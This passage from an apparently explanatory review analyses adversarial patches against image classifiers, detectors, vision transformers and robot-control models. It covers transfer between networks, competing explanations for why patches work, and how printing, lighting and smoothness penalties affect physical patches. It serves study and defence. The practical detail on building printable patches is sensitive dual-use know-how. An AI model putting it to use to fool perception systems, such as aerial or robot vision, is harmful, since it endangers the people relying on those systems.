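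Kimhi and colleagues made their small patches by shrinking ones trained at 50 pixels, and patches trained at the smaller size might do better. Their maps are also based on only about 110 million tests, out of about 19 billion possible combinations of image, patch, size and position.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect of position for targeted attacks. They used Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that most affect a class's score, and put the patch at the peak of the target class's map. A patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image, succeeded 98% of the time on ResNet-50 when placed this way and 5% at random positions. On Swin-B, a transformer, the rates were 99% and 7%.

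There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Kazoom and colleagues call the attack black-box, but they train the patch generator on the attacked network's output probabilities. At the centre of the image, their patch for the transformer ViT-B/16 succeeded less often at 64 pixels (80%) than at 32 (97%), whereas other experiments find that larger patches work better. The random-position results for two different transformers are also identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Position probably matters a great deal for small targeted patches, but the exact gap is uncertain.

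In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) studied position, size and shape together. They fitted each patch to one view of one scene, then used a 3D reconstruction to render the scene from other viewpoints. On ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, targeted success was highest near the original view and dropped sharply when the image shifted sideways or vertically. Larger patches generally succeeded more often, but they too failed once the view changed enough. Round and square patches did about equally well.

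### Networks the attacker has never used

The ten ready-made patches that Pintor and colleagues published as ImageNet-Patch are each 50 pixels wide, about 5% of the image, and all come from the same three networks: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. These are some of the results, averaged over the ten patches:

| Network | Used in training the patches | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target ranks first |
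|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | No | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |

The patches make unseen networks much less accurate but rarely make them output the target class. Inception v3 lost 28 points of accuracy but output the target on only about one image in ten. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 15 points and almost never output the target. The last column counts only target outputs, so it understates how vulnerable this network is. Kimhi and colleagues, who count any wrong label as a success, got a 36% success rate with the "plate" patch on a network of the same kind.

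On Inception v3, which the patch was not made for, the target was among the top five classes on 31.7% of images, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. So the patch does raise the target's score on an unseen network, but often not by enough to make it the top class. This helps to explain why a patch needs to be larger to work on networks it was not made for.

A larger patch can make up for weaker transfer to another network, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the target's score must rise by 10 points to overtake the leading class, and each 1% of the image that the patch covers adds 2 points on the training network. A patch covering 5% of the image is then enough. If only a quarter of that effect carries over to another network, the same patch adds 2.5 points there, and the attacker needs to cover 20% of the image. The effects of pixels in a deep network don't simply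 add up like this, but the example is consistent with the results so far. Pintor and colleagues' patches, at 5% of the image, succeeded on at most about one image in ten, while the notebook's patch, at 20%, succeeded on 14 out of 16. The notebook's test was also easier, because VGG-19 closely resembles one of the networks used in training. Brown and colleagues' printed patch likewise fooled a phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

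Training on several networks favours patterns whose effect carries over, but it can't help much if the unseen network relies on quite different features.

The number of classes probably matters too. *TPatch* (2024), a paper on patches that work only when the attacker activates them, argues that two networks agree on a smaller range of inputs for any one class with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with the 80 classes of a common object-detection dataset. A patch made on one network is therefore less likely to make another predict the attacker's chosen class. The argument is theoretical and applies only to this targeted transfer, since adding classes doesn't make it harder to produce just any wrong label.

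Studies of other vision systems also find that a patch's success against a new model depends on how similar that model is to the one it was trained on. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a patch trained on one segmentation network was useful in practice only against that network, and that patches transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers.

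*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tested patches made on models of varying similarity to the attacked model, OpenVLA, which controls a robot. Without a patch, the robot completed 68.75% of its tasks. Patches made on OpenVLA's direct ancestor cut this to 33.2%, and patches made on a model with the same language component but a different image component cut it to 43.8%. Patches made on a model that shared neither component had little more effect than a random pattern.

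### Transformers

Most of the networks above are convolutional, so they build up their answer from small local filters. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of squares, often 16 pixels wide, and relates every square to every other. Vision transformers became widespread only after the 2017 experiment, so its results don't show whether patches also work on them.

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested the ten ImageNet-Patch patches on ten classifiers, using 5,000 images. VGG-16 predicted the patch's target class on 11.7% of images and ResNet-50 on 7.0%, but ViT-B/16 did so on only 0.71% and Swin-Tiny on 0.67%. The patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.7% to 60.9%, but ViT-B/16's only from 85.1% to 82.7%.

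It is tempting to conclude that transformers resist patches. But these patches came from three older convolutional networks, so the test measures transfer between very different designs. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained universal, targeted patches on the transformers themselves and pasted them at random positions:

| Width of patch | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B/16 |
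|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels (4.6% of image) | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 pixels (8.2%) | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 pixels (12.8%) | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

A white-box patch on a transformer needs roughly the same share of the image as Brown and colleagues' patches did on convolutional networks. Success can also depend steeply on size. In the table, making the patch a third wider raised its success rate on ViT-B/16 tenfold, so a test at 48 pixels alone would have made that network look safe. The larger ViT-L/16 was slightly harder to fool, while Swin-B was the easiest at every size. Shao adds that patches transfer poorly between these models and that the Swin patch looks nothing like the ViT ones.

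Shao's random positions during training seem to have removed most of the sensitivity to grid alignment found in an earlier attack on transformers. Random positions had much the same effect for Karmon and colleagues on Inception v3. The earlier paper, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), made patches for DeiT-small, another transformer. Each patch was the size of one grid square and made for a single image. Their success rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9% when they no longer lined up with the grid.

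Patches can also transfer better when the test images are noisy. When Kumar and Agarwal added image noise such as random bright and dark pixels, the target rate on ResNet-50 rose from 7.0% to as much as 30.3%. On ViT-B/16 it rose from 0.71% to 5.7%, and on Swin-Tiny from 0.67% to 10.8%. Noise alone would rarely produce the patch's target label, so it most likely helps by weakening the evidence for the real object.

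Cools and colleagues gave their patches an easier task. The four transformers they attacked had only two classes, person and non-person. Success ranged from 40.0% to 99.97%, with 65.2% for the transformer based on DINOv3, a model that Meta released in 2025. They trained a separate patch for each model, so the transfer they report from convolutional networks to transformers is of the training method, not the patches. The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the image at random positions, so they must have hidden much of the person in many pictures.

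## Why a small patch can override the rest of the scene

When a patch covers a tenth of a photograph of a banana, the banana is usually still in plain view, yet the classifier labels the photograph "toaster". Brown and colleagues offered an explanation, but they presented it as a belief and didn't test it. Later experiments support parts of it and also suggest that networks add up evidence from the whole picture rather than picking out one item.

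### The saliency explanation

The argument has three premises:

1. Training photographs often contain several things, but each photograph has only one correct label.
2. The network must therefore learn to report the most salient item in the picture.
3. The patch is much more salient than any real object, so the network reports the patch's class.

"Salient" here refers to network saliency, which is how strongly something drives the model's answer, rather than human saliency, which is how strongly it draws a person's eye. Brown and colleagues use the word for both, since they also describe disguised patches as less salient to a human observer. The two can differ. A sheet of neon paper catches the eye but may barely affect any class's score, and a well-disguised patch may strongly affect a class's score while drawing little attention.

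ImageNet gives one label to pictures of several things, but patches may not depend on this. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) made universal patches for a network trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs that can each have several of 20 labels. Their ordinary patches produced the target class on 92.6% to 100% of test images, depending on the class. However, the network was based on VGG-19, which researchers usually train on ImageNet first, so ImageNet's single labels may still have had an effect.

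The argument that single labels teach a network to report the most salient item is weaker. Training rewards the correct label however the network arrives at it. A network could pick out one object or add up clues from the whole image, including the kitchen table under the banana, and either method would work on most training photographs.

The claim that the patch is more salient than real objects risks being circular. If "salient" only means "whatever determines the answer", every successful patch is salient by definition, so saliency can't explain why the patch works. Testing the claim requires a measure of saliency that doesn't depend on whether the patch succeeded.

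### Undoing the error with gradients

Karmon and colleagues tried to provide such a measure. They took photographs that a patch had caused Inception v3 to mislabel, and changed pixels anywhere in the picture, by gradient steps, until the error went away. The steps raised the score of the original class in one version and lowered the score of the target class in the other. The researchers then added up the absolute changes at each pixel, expecting them to concentrate in the patch if it had captured the network's attention.

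The changes often weren't concentrated in the patch. For a killer whale that the network classified as a baseball, many of the changes fell inside the patch, but at least as many fell outside it, and some of those accentuated the whale's body. For a sports car that the network classified as an iPod with 98% confidence, almost all the changes fell outside the patch.

Karmon and colleagues repeated this for 28 patches on 100 images each. In every picture they found the 42-pixel square with the most change, and checked whether it overlapped the patch, which was the same size and always in the bottom right corner:

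| Pixel values in the patch | Direction of the steps | Overlap, by largest single change | Overlap, by total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Towards original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Unlimited | Away from target | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid | Towards original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid | Away from target | 0.7% | 5.2% |

A randomly placed 42-pixel square would overlap a patch in the corner of a 299-pixel image about 2.7% of the time, because only 42 × 42 of its 258 × 258 possible positions touch the patch. Two of the eight percentages are about twice that baseline, and the other six are well below it. If the patch were the most salient region by this measure, the percentages should be close to 100%.

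The experiment refutes one version of the saliency claim, that small pixel changes affect the answer most when they are inside the patch. It can't refute the claim that the patch determines the answer, because the patch was the only thing Karmon and colleagues had added to the picture and so must have caused the error.

A patch can add a lot to a class score even when the gradient at the patch is small, because a gradient measures only the effect of a small change. Suppose a patch adds 10σ(*s*) points to the "baseball" score, where *s* is the strength of the patch's pattern and σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. At *s* = 6 the patch adds 9.98 points, but the score changes by only 0.025 points per unit of *s*. If a feature elsewhere in the picture changes the score by 1 point per unit, the gradient there is about 40 times as large. Covering the patch would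 still lower the score by nearly 10 points.

Training may also have flattened the gradient inside Karmon and colleagues' patches, because it follows the gradient uphill and the gradient is small near a peak. Patches restricted to valid pixel values can get stuck at the limit of that range while the gradient still points beyond it, which might be why they overlapped more often when measured by total change. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by running the same test on half-trained patches.

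The direction of the steps also matters, because steps chosen to make a picture more like a killer whale naturally lead to the whale. Lowering the baseball score is the fairer test, and it gave nearly the same percentages, so this objection doesn't account for the result.

### Heat maps give a different answer

Grad-CAM, the method Kazoom and colleagues used to choose positions, combines gradients with the strength of the activity inside the network, and its heat maps often highlight the patch. Subramanya and colleagues put ordinary targeted patches covering 8.2% of the image in a corner, then measured how much of the heat map for the target class fell on the patch. The share was 76% on VGG-19, 71% on DenseNet-121 and 62% on ResNet-34, compared with the 8.2% that an even spread would give.

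Their universal patches for PASCAL VOC were less consistent. The "TV" patch drew 98.2% of the heat. The "bus" patch drew 0.0% but still succeeded on 92.6% of images, and the "plant" patch drew 1.1% and succeeded on 98.7%. Subramanya and colleagues could also train patches to stay dark on the map while still producing the target class on most images. A bright spot on a heat map is therefore decent evidence that a patch matters, but the map is hardly useful for ruling a patch out.

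Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, found the same weakness in many other tools. They trained networks to give a fixed wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain small picture, such as a smiley, then tested whether 16 methods could locate it. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, and only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, did so consistently. Occlusion comes closest to addressing the question raised by the saliency explanation because it tests the effect of removing something. A planted trigger is not an adversarial patch, but in both cases the researchers know exactly where the cause is.

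### A toaster patch in front of a detector

An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it separately, so it isn't limited to one label per image. Based on the saliency explanation, Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label a toaster patch "toaster" without changing its labels for the other objects.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, made a patch that does much more than this. They attacked YOLOv3, a fast detector that divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes, confidences and classes for each cell. Their objective is

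$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,t}\big[J(h(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y)\big]$$

where δ is the patch, *h* is the detector, *y* is the list of real objects in image *x*, and *J* is the detector's error on that list. The attack has no target label. Every grid cell that overlaps a real object contributes to the error, so the patch gains most when the detector misses everything. Lee and Kolter averaged over images, positions, small tilts, brightness and patch widths from 80 to 120 pixels, or about 4% to 8% of the image.

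They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. They also tested DPatch, an earlier attack by Liu and colleagues (2018), which trains the patch to be the one object in the picture that the detector reports:

| Patch | mAP with valid pixel values | mAP with unlimited pixel values |
|---|---|---|
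| None | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| DPatch | 39.6 | 9.2 |
| Lee and Kolter | 13.8 | 0.25 |

(The patches with valid values appeared at random positions, and the others were always in the top left corner.)

Lee and Kolter also printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam, and it suppressed detections of objects it didn't touch. The patch had less effect on objects far from it and failed on those the detector was most confident about.

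This shows that a patch can affect distant parts of a scene, but it isn't a fair test of the 2017 prediction. Brown and colleagues were writing about a patch trained to look like a toaster to the network, whereas Lee and Kolter trained theirs to make the detector miss everything else. DPatch is a closer match, and with valid pixel values it behaved roughly as predicted. Lee and Kolter report that the detector often found the patch with high confidence and kept detecting the other objects. They also say it was only marginally more effective than a random image, so much of the drop to 39.6 may come from the patch covering objects.

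With unlimited pixel values, though, a DPatch in a corner of the image cut mAP to 9.2. The prediction seems to hold for moderate signals but fail for extreme ones.

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, saw both effects in a traffic light detector. A universal patch covering 0.45% of the image cut mAP from 41 to 9, but the share of real lights that the detector found fell only from 47% to 37%, so most of the damage came from detections of lights that weren't there. After they trained the detector to resist patches, a new patch made against it looked something like a traffic light, and in their example the detector kept its correct detections. This result is close to what Brown and colleagues predicted, although it comes from a hardened model.

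Even ordinary objects can affect detections elsewhere in an image. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into an image of a living room, which made a detector miss a cup and some books and, at one position, relabel a chair as a couch. Across 29 images, pasted objects substantially changed the detections at 20.6% of the many positions tested. When the researchers counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the other objects, the figure was 4.5%.

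They attribute part of this to feature interference, in which the pixels around an object affect the features a detector uses to identify it. In one picture, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blanking everything except the cat changed the label to "cat", and then adding random noise outside the cat's bounding box changed it to "dog". So the prediction that a patch will "not affect other portions of the image" was too strong even for patches that nobody optimised. Ordinary objects have only a small effect, however, and an attacker has to train a patch to produce a large one.

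### Adding up evidence

An alternative explanation is that a patch packs a lot of evidence for the target class into a small area, and the network adds this to the evidence from the rest of the image. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) studies how this works in ResNet-50.

Near its end, ResNet-50 represents a standard image as a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors. It averages the 49 vectors and computes the class scores from the average. Because these steps are linear, the result is the same as computing class scores at each grid position and averaging those. Each position responds to a window 483 pixels wide, which is larger than the image, so a patch in any corner falls within the window of most positions. The patch has less influence on distant positions because each position responds mainly to the centre of its window.

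Xiang and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with patches covering 3% of the pixels. The share of positions whose own top class was wrong rose from 59.9% on clean images to 84.4% on patched ones, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the patched images. Even on clean images, the top class is wrong at most positions, so a correct answer depends on a minority of positions with high scores for the right class.

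A patch can exploit the same arithmetic. Xiang and colleagues found that it tends to create extremely large scores for the wrong class. In a made-up example, a dog gives "dog" a score of 8 at 30 positions, a patch gives "toaster" a score of 60 at 5 positions, and all other scores are zero. Averaged over all 49 positions, the score is 240/49, or 4.9, for "dog" and 300/49, or 6.1, for "toaster". "Toaster" gets the higher average from a sixth as many positions because nothing limits how much one position can contribute.

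This account keeps the idea that a patch is stronger than real objects but drops the idea that the network selects one item. It also fits Kumar and Agarwal's finding that patches work better on noisy images, where the evidence for the real object is weaker.

Faint universal patterns seem to have a similar effect. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes an experiment that compared the network's output for an image, for a pattern and for the two together. Universal patterns dominated the combined output, but patterns made for one image did not. This suggests that a universal pattern acts as a feature by itself, while a pattern made for one image depends on that image.

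### Natural photographs that act as patches

If patches work by concentrating features of the target class, they should look like the target, and they often do, as in Karmon and colleagues' work. Lee and Kolter's patch contained zebra stripes even though they didn't target any class. The detector's precision was lowest for zebras out of all 80 classes, perhaps because it detected zebras on the patch.

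Resemblance alone is weak evidence, though. Casper and colleagues point out that a synthetic patch with visible fur may work through the fur or through some pattern that people don't notice. Natural photographs avoid this problem because nobody has optimised their pixels.

Casper and colleagues searched 265,457 natural images for patches that would work on ResNet-18. For each pair of classes, they first made ten synthetic patches with an image generator. They then selected the 300 natural images that produced the activity inside the network most similar to that of the synthetic patches, leaving out any for which the network ranked the target class in its top ten. They tested these 300 at random positions, with each covering about 15% of the picture, and kept the best ten.

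They ran the search for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, pairing each with the five classes that the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 images this produced, 3,451 (6.9%) worked as targeted patches at least half the time on photographs of the original class. Many of the successful patches are easy to describe. For example, patches showing cats made the network label envelopes as "cartons", and patches showing young children made it label tandem bicycles as "tricycles".

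The 6.9% success rate applies only to natural images that had passed the screening. The pairs were also easy, because the network already tended to confuse the two classes. As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class, screened them just as strictly, and got a success rate of 10.4%. Pieces of the real target therefore worked somewhat better than natural images that only resembled it to the network, as the feature account would predict.

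Natural images work less well as patches when the two classes are unrelated. Casper and colleagues tried to get images of ten kinds of clothing classified as ten traffic-related classes, such as "fire engine". Only one of 1,000 natural images worked at least half the time, while most synthetic patches did. Natural features can change a close decision, but changing a confident one seems to need a stronger signal than photographs normally provide.

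A patch's effect in a scene can differ from the label the network gives it in isolation. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* reports, for each method it compares, 250 universal, targeted patches that the network doesn't assign to the target class when they appear alone. If a patch were just a concentrated version of the target object, such as a toaster, the network should recognize it most easily by itself. Some of these patches came from training that discouraged the target label for the patch alone, so they may be unusual.

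### Attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer has another route by which one square of the image can affect all the others. It represents each square as a list of numbers called a token. At every layer it computes a query, a key and a value from each token, and combines them as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where *d* is the length of each query and key. Each token receives a weighted average of all the values, and the weight is large where its query matches another token's key. This "attention" is a calculation and has nothing to do with human saliency.

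ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, one for each of the 196 squares in the image and one that gathers information for classifying it. If all the attention scores are equal, each token gets about 0.5% of the weight. If a patch raises the score for its own token by 8, that token gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 196), or about 94%, of the weight, and the rest of the image hardly contributes.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues showed in *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) that attackers can train for this directly. In the trained networks they examined, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another. An attacker who moves the patch's key towards the query cluster can therefore make it match most queries at once.

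Ordinary gradients largely miss this opportunity. A patch can change the attention weights or the values, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the weights is typically about 20 times smaller, because the softmax is nearly flat where these networks operate. They therefore added a term that rewards a high match before the softmax. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images with a patch 16 pixels wide in the top left corner, made separately for each image:

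| Network | No patch | Ordinary attack | With attention term | Ordinary, with momentum | Attention term and momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | – | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

(Momentum carries part of each update over into the next.)

The attention term helps, but momentum alone helps almost as much on ViT-B/16 and far more on DeiT-B. So these results don't show that attention is the main reason patches work on classifiers.

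The evidence is stronger for DETR, a detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues trained patches only to attract attention in the first transformer layer, without using any class or the detector's output. In one version of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image cut mAP from 54.4 to 2.05, while an ordinary attack cut it to 31.8. They ignored boxes that lay mostly on the patch when calculating mAP, so the drop reflects the patch's effect on the rest of the scene. In another version, mAP fell only from 53.0 to 29.5.

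A patch can therefore override a scene without containing the features of any chosen class. These patches weren't universal, and they weren't targeted in the main classifier tests, so this finding doesn't replace the explanation that the toaster sticker works because it contains toaster features. It does come closest to giving the phrase "capturing the network's attention" a precise meaning.

### A feature that follows the patch

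In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of a universal patch inside models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They switched the patch on and off while the robot worked, and picked the feature whose activity most consistently changed with the patch.

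Correlation doesn't show that the feature causes the failures, so they also tried suppressing it whenever a detector found a patch. When the patch was visible for ten short intervals, suppression raised the success rate of the model π0.5 from 26.0% to 32.4%. The rate was 54.4% without any attack, so suppression recovered less than a quarter of the loss. When the patch stayed in view throughout, suppression lowered the success rate from 12.4% to 9.0%. The feature probably accounts for some of the patch's effect, but most of the effect must have other causes.

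The internal signal also does not seem specific to attacks. The detector, which reads the model's internal activity, flagged every frame containing a patch of random noise, but few containing a plain white or black patch. It may be responding to unusual texture.

Horiba and colleagues also pasted in a picture of a robot gripper that they hadn't optimised. With ten intervals, it cut the success rate to 4.4%, compared with 26.0% under the optimised patch. The gripper picture can only have worked through features the model already used, and it makes sense for a robot controller to respond strongly to anything that looks like its own gripper.

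## What printing and photographing do to a patch

Most of the success rates so far come from digital tests, in which the classifier receives exactly the pixel values that training produced. With a printed patch, the printer, the light in the room, the lens and the camera's software all change those values before they reach the classifier. Researchers disagreed early on about whether attacks could survive these changes. As *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts, Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that some did, and Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that realistic changes of view defeated them. Athalye and colleagues' turtle and Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign then fooled classifiers from many viewpoints, but Lu and colleagues showed that the altered stop signs did not fool the leading object detectors.

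### From the file to the paper

A printer can produce only a limited range of colours, called its gamut. When a file contains a colour outside the gamut, the printer's software substitutes one that the inks can produce. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours on one printer, scanned it and compared each result with the colour in the file. The median difference was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale on which a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Average colourfulness fell by 46%, so a vivid patch prints noticeably duller.

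Most printers make pale shades by dithering, scattering tiny dots of ink with bare paper between them. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers that read marks on ballots, notes that earlier work on physical attacks omitted this step. Dithering probably matters less for a sticker on a table than for a scanned ballot, because a camera a metre away blurs the dots together.

The type of paper also affects how a patch looks in a photograph. Glossy paper generally gives deeper colours than plain paper, but it can reflect lamplight into the lens and wash out part of the pattern. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) reports that Sharif and colleagues printed their eyeglass frames on glossy paper with an inkjet printer.

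### From the paper to the classifier

A warm lamp shifts every colour on the patch towards yellow, and a shadow darkens part of it. The camera adjusts exposure and colour balance to suit the whole scene, so the same sticker can have different pixel values beside a white wall and beside a dark one. The camera then compresses the picture, and a program shrinks it to the classifier's input size.

An attacker can measure the colour changes instead of modelling each one. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, prints a board of reference colours, photographs it, and trains a small neural network to predict the photographed colours from the originals. The attacker then applies the network's predictions to the patch while optimising it. *TRAP* reports that patches optimised without this step generally lose their effect once printed. The method should work just as well for classifiers,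 since it adjusts the colours before any model receives them. However, each calibration fits only one combination of printer, camera and lighting.

Viewing angle changes the patch's shape in the photo. If a flat patch turns away from the camera by an angle θ, its apparent width shrinks to cos θ times the original, which is 71% at 45° and 50% at 60°. The nearer edge also looks longer than the farther one.

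Distance makes the patch smaller and merges its fine detail. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many patch pixels fall across one image pixel as

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

where *R* is the number of pixels along one side of the patch, *s* is its printed width and *g* is the width of the scene that one image pixel covers. Take a sticker 10 cm wide with 299 pixels to a side, on a stretch of table 50 cm wide that fills a classifier's 224-pixel input. Each image pixel covers about 0.22 cm, so ρ is about 6.7, and each image pixel averages roughly 45 patch pixels. Poor focus or a moving camera blurs the pattern further.

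The 2017 training covered only some of these changes. The ranges below come from Brown and colleagues' notebook:

| Change | Simulated in the 2017 training? |
|---|---|
| Position in the frame | Yes |
| Size, and therefore distance | Yes, from 10% to 100% of image width |
| Rotation within the picture | Yes, up to 22.5° either way |
| Turning away from the camera | No |
| Ink, paper and dithering | No |
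| Lighting and shadows | No |
| Poor focus and motion blur | No |
| Exposure, colour balance and compression | No |

The training photographs presumably showed scenes in varied lighting, but the pasted patch kept the same colours in all of them. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker needs no prior knowledge of the lighting or the camera angle. Since the training varied neither the light on the patch nor its tilt, the only evidence for that claim is how the patch performed when they printed it.

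### The banana and the phone app

Brown and colleagues printed the patch on a standard colour printer and tested it in various real scenes. The paper shows one of these, a table with a banana, where adding the sticker changed VGG-16's classification from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. The advice to keep the sticker within 20 degrees of upright roughly matches the range of rotation used in training.

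They don't report how many photographs they took or what share of them succeeded, so the demonstration shows that a printed patch can work, but not how often. It worked on a network used to train it, even though the training ignored ink and lighting. The 99% also suggests that the attack had some margin in that scene. People naturally illustrate a paper with a case that worked, but even if the photograph had been a single trial picked at random, one success would be compatible with a true rate as low as 5%.

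Brown and colleagues also tried the sticker on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app they had not designed it to fool. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture, more than in the banana photograph. They suggest this may be because they did not optimise the patch for printing.

That is possible, but the app test combined an unfamiliar model with the effects of printing and photographing the patch. The unfamiliar model may have been the bigger obstacle, because a smaller print of the same patch fooled VGG-16 in the banana photograph, and patches transferred poorly between networks in digital tests. A cleaner test would give the same photographs of one scene to a network used to train the patch and to one that was not.

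### Penalties for unprintable colours and fine detail

Sharif and colleagues had already introduced two penalties to help a pattern survive printing. The non-printability score (NPS) is high when a patch uses colours that the printer can't produce. Wiyatno and colleagues trace it to the slight colour shifts that Sharif and colleagues noticed in print. A common form is

$$\text{NPS}(p) = \sum_i \min_{c \in C} |p_i - c|$$

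where *C* is a list of printable colours and $p_i$ is the colour of pixel *i*. Each pixel adds its distance from the nearest printable colour.

Total variation (TV) is high when neighbouring pixels differ a lot. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, define it as

$$\text{TV}(p) = \sum_i \sqrt{h_i^2 + v_i^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the difference between pixel *i* and the next pixel in its row, and $v_i$ is the difference between pixel *i* and the next pixel in its column.

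Suppose a patch has three rows of three grey pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the printer can produce only the shades 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Counting TV over the four pixels that have both neighbours gives:

| Pattern | NPS | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Checkerboard of 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| One column of 0, two columns of 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| All pixels 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

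Rearranging the same colours changes TV but not NPS. The plain grey square has the best possible score on both, and it would be useless as an attack, so the attacker adds the penalties to the usual loss with weights δ and γ:

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[-\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big] + \delta\,\text{NPS}(p) + \gamma\,\text{TV}(p)$$

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) combined the same two penalties with a loss that trains the patch to hide people from a detector. Later work on detectors has largely kept this combination.

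### What printable colours cost

The score depends on the list *C*, which is usually a generic set of colours. Shrestha and colleagues replaced it with the colours from their scanned chart. They trained decals for vehicle roofs, meant to hide the vehicle from a vision system in aerial images. Two sets of decals shared all 17 recorded training settings and differed only in whether the available colours were evenly spaced digital colours or the measured inks. Each set had three training runs.

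In simulated scenes, the measured inks had mixed effects on the attack. They clearly raised the models' failure rate on three of six segmentation networks, including DeepLabv3, where it rose from 65.5% to 77.5%. They lowered it by about 12 percentage points on CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes its class from a written prompt, and by one or two points on two of four detectors.

The choice of hues seems to matter most for these gains. Shrestha and colleagues used 11 more patches to test whether duller colours or a smaller palette steer training towards patterns that survive the camera, and found no support for this explanation. Patches made with three random palettes, which had the same number of inks and similar lightness and colourfulness, succeeded 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% of the time. However, the researchers trained only one patch per palette and don't know why certain hues work better.

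None of these models is a classifier, but Yuan and Zhang tested classifiers in rendered scenes. They varied the weight on NPS from 0 to 0.5 and found little difference in targeted success, which fits the view that limiting a patch to printable colours does little to weaken an attack.

But neither comparison can show how much the penalty helps when a patch is printed, because a rendered patch keeps its colours whether or not a printer could produce them. A direct test would be to print two patches, one trained with the penalty and one without, and photograph both. Without that test, NPS is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is unmeasured, and Brown and colleagues' suggestion about the phone app is still a guess.

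### Smooth patterns and distance

Smoothness helps a patch's pattern survive being photographed, because a camera can average neighbouring patch pixels. If the checkerboard of 0 and 1 covered a larger area and each image pixel averaged a two-by-two square of patch pixels, every image pixel would be 0.5. The checkerboard would become plain grey, while a broad black stripe would still be visible. This averaging happens before the picture reaches a model, so it affects both classifiers and detectors.

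The measured benefit of the TV penalty varies a good deal. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, trained patches to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector. In digital tests, they measured how far the patches reduced the detector's confidence that a car was present:

| Weight on TV | Average reduction in confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2% |
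| 1 | 80.8% |
| 2.5 | 79.4% |
| 5.5 | 72.5% |
| 20 | 53.5% |
| 40 | 47.2% |

A very high weight smooths the patch into nearly uniform colour, so the decline at the bottom is expected. But having no penalty was worst of all, even without printing. Cars seen from above occupy few pixels, so these patches probably shrink enough to lose most of their fine detail.

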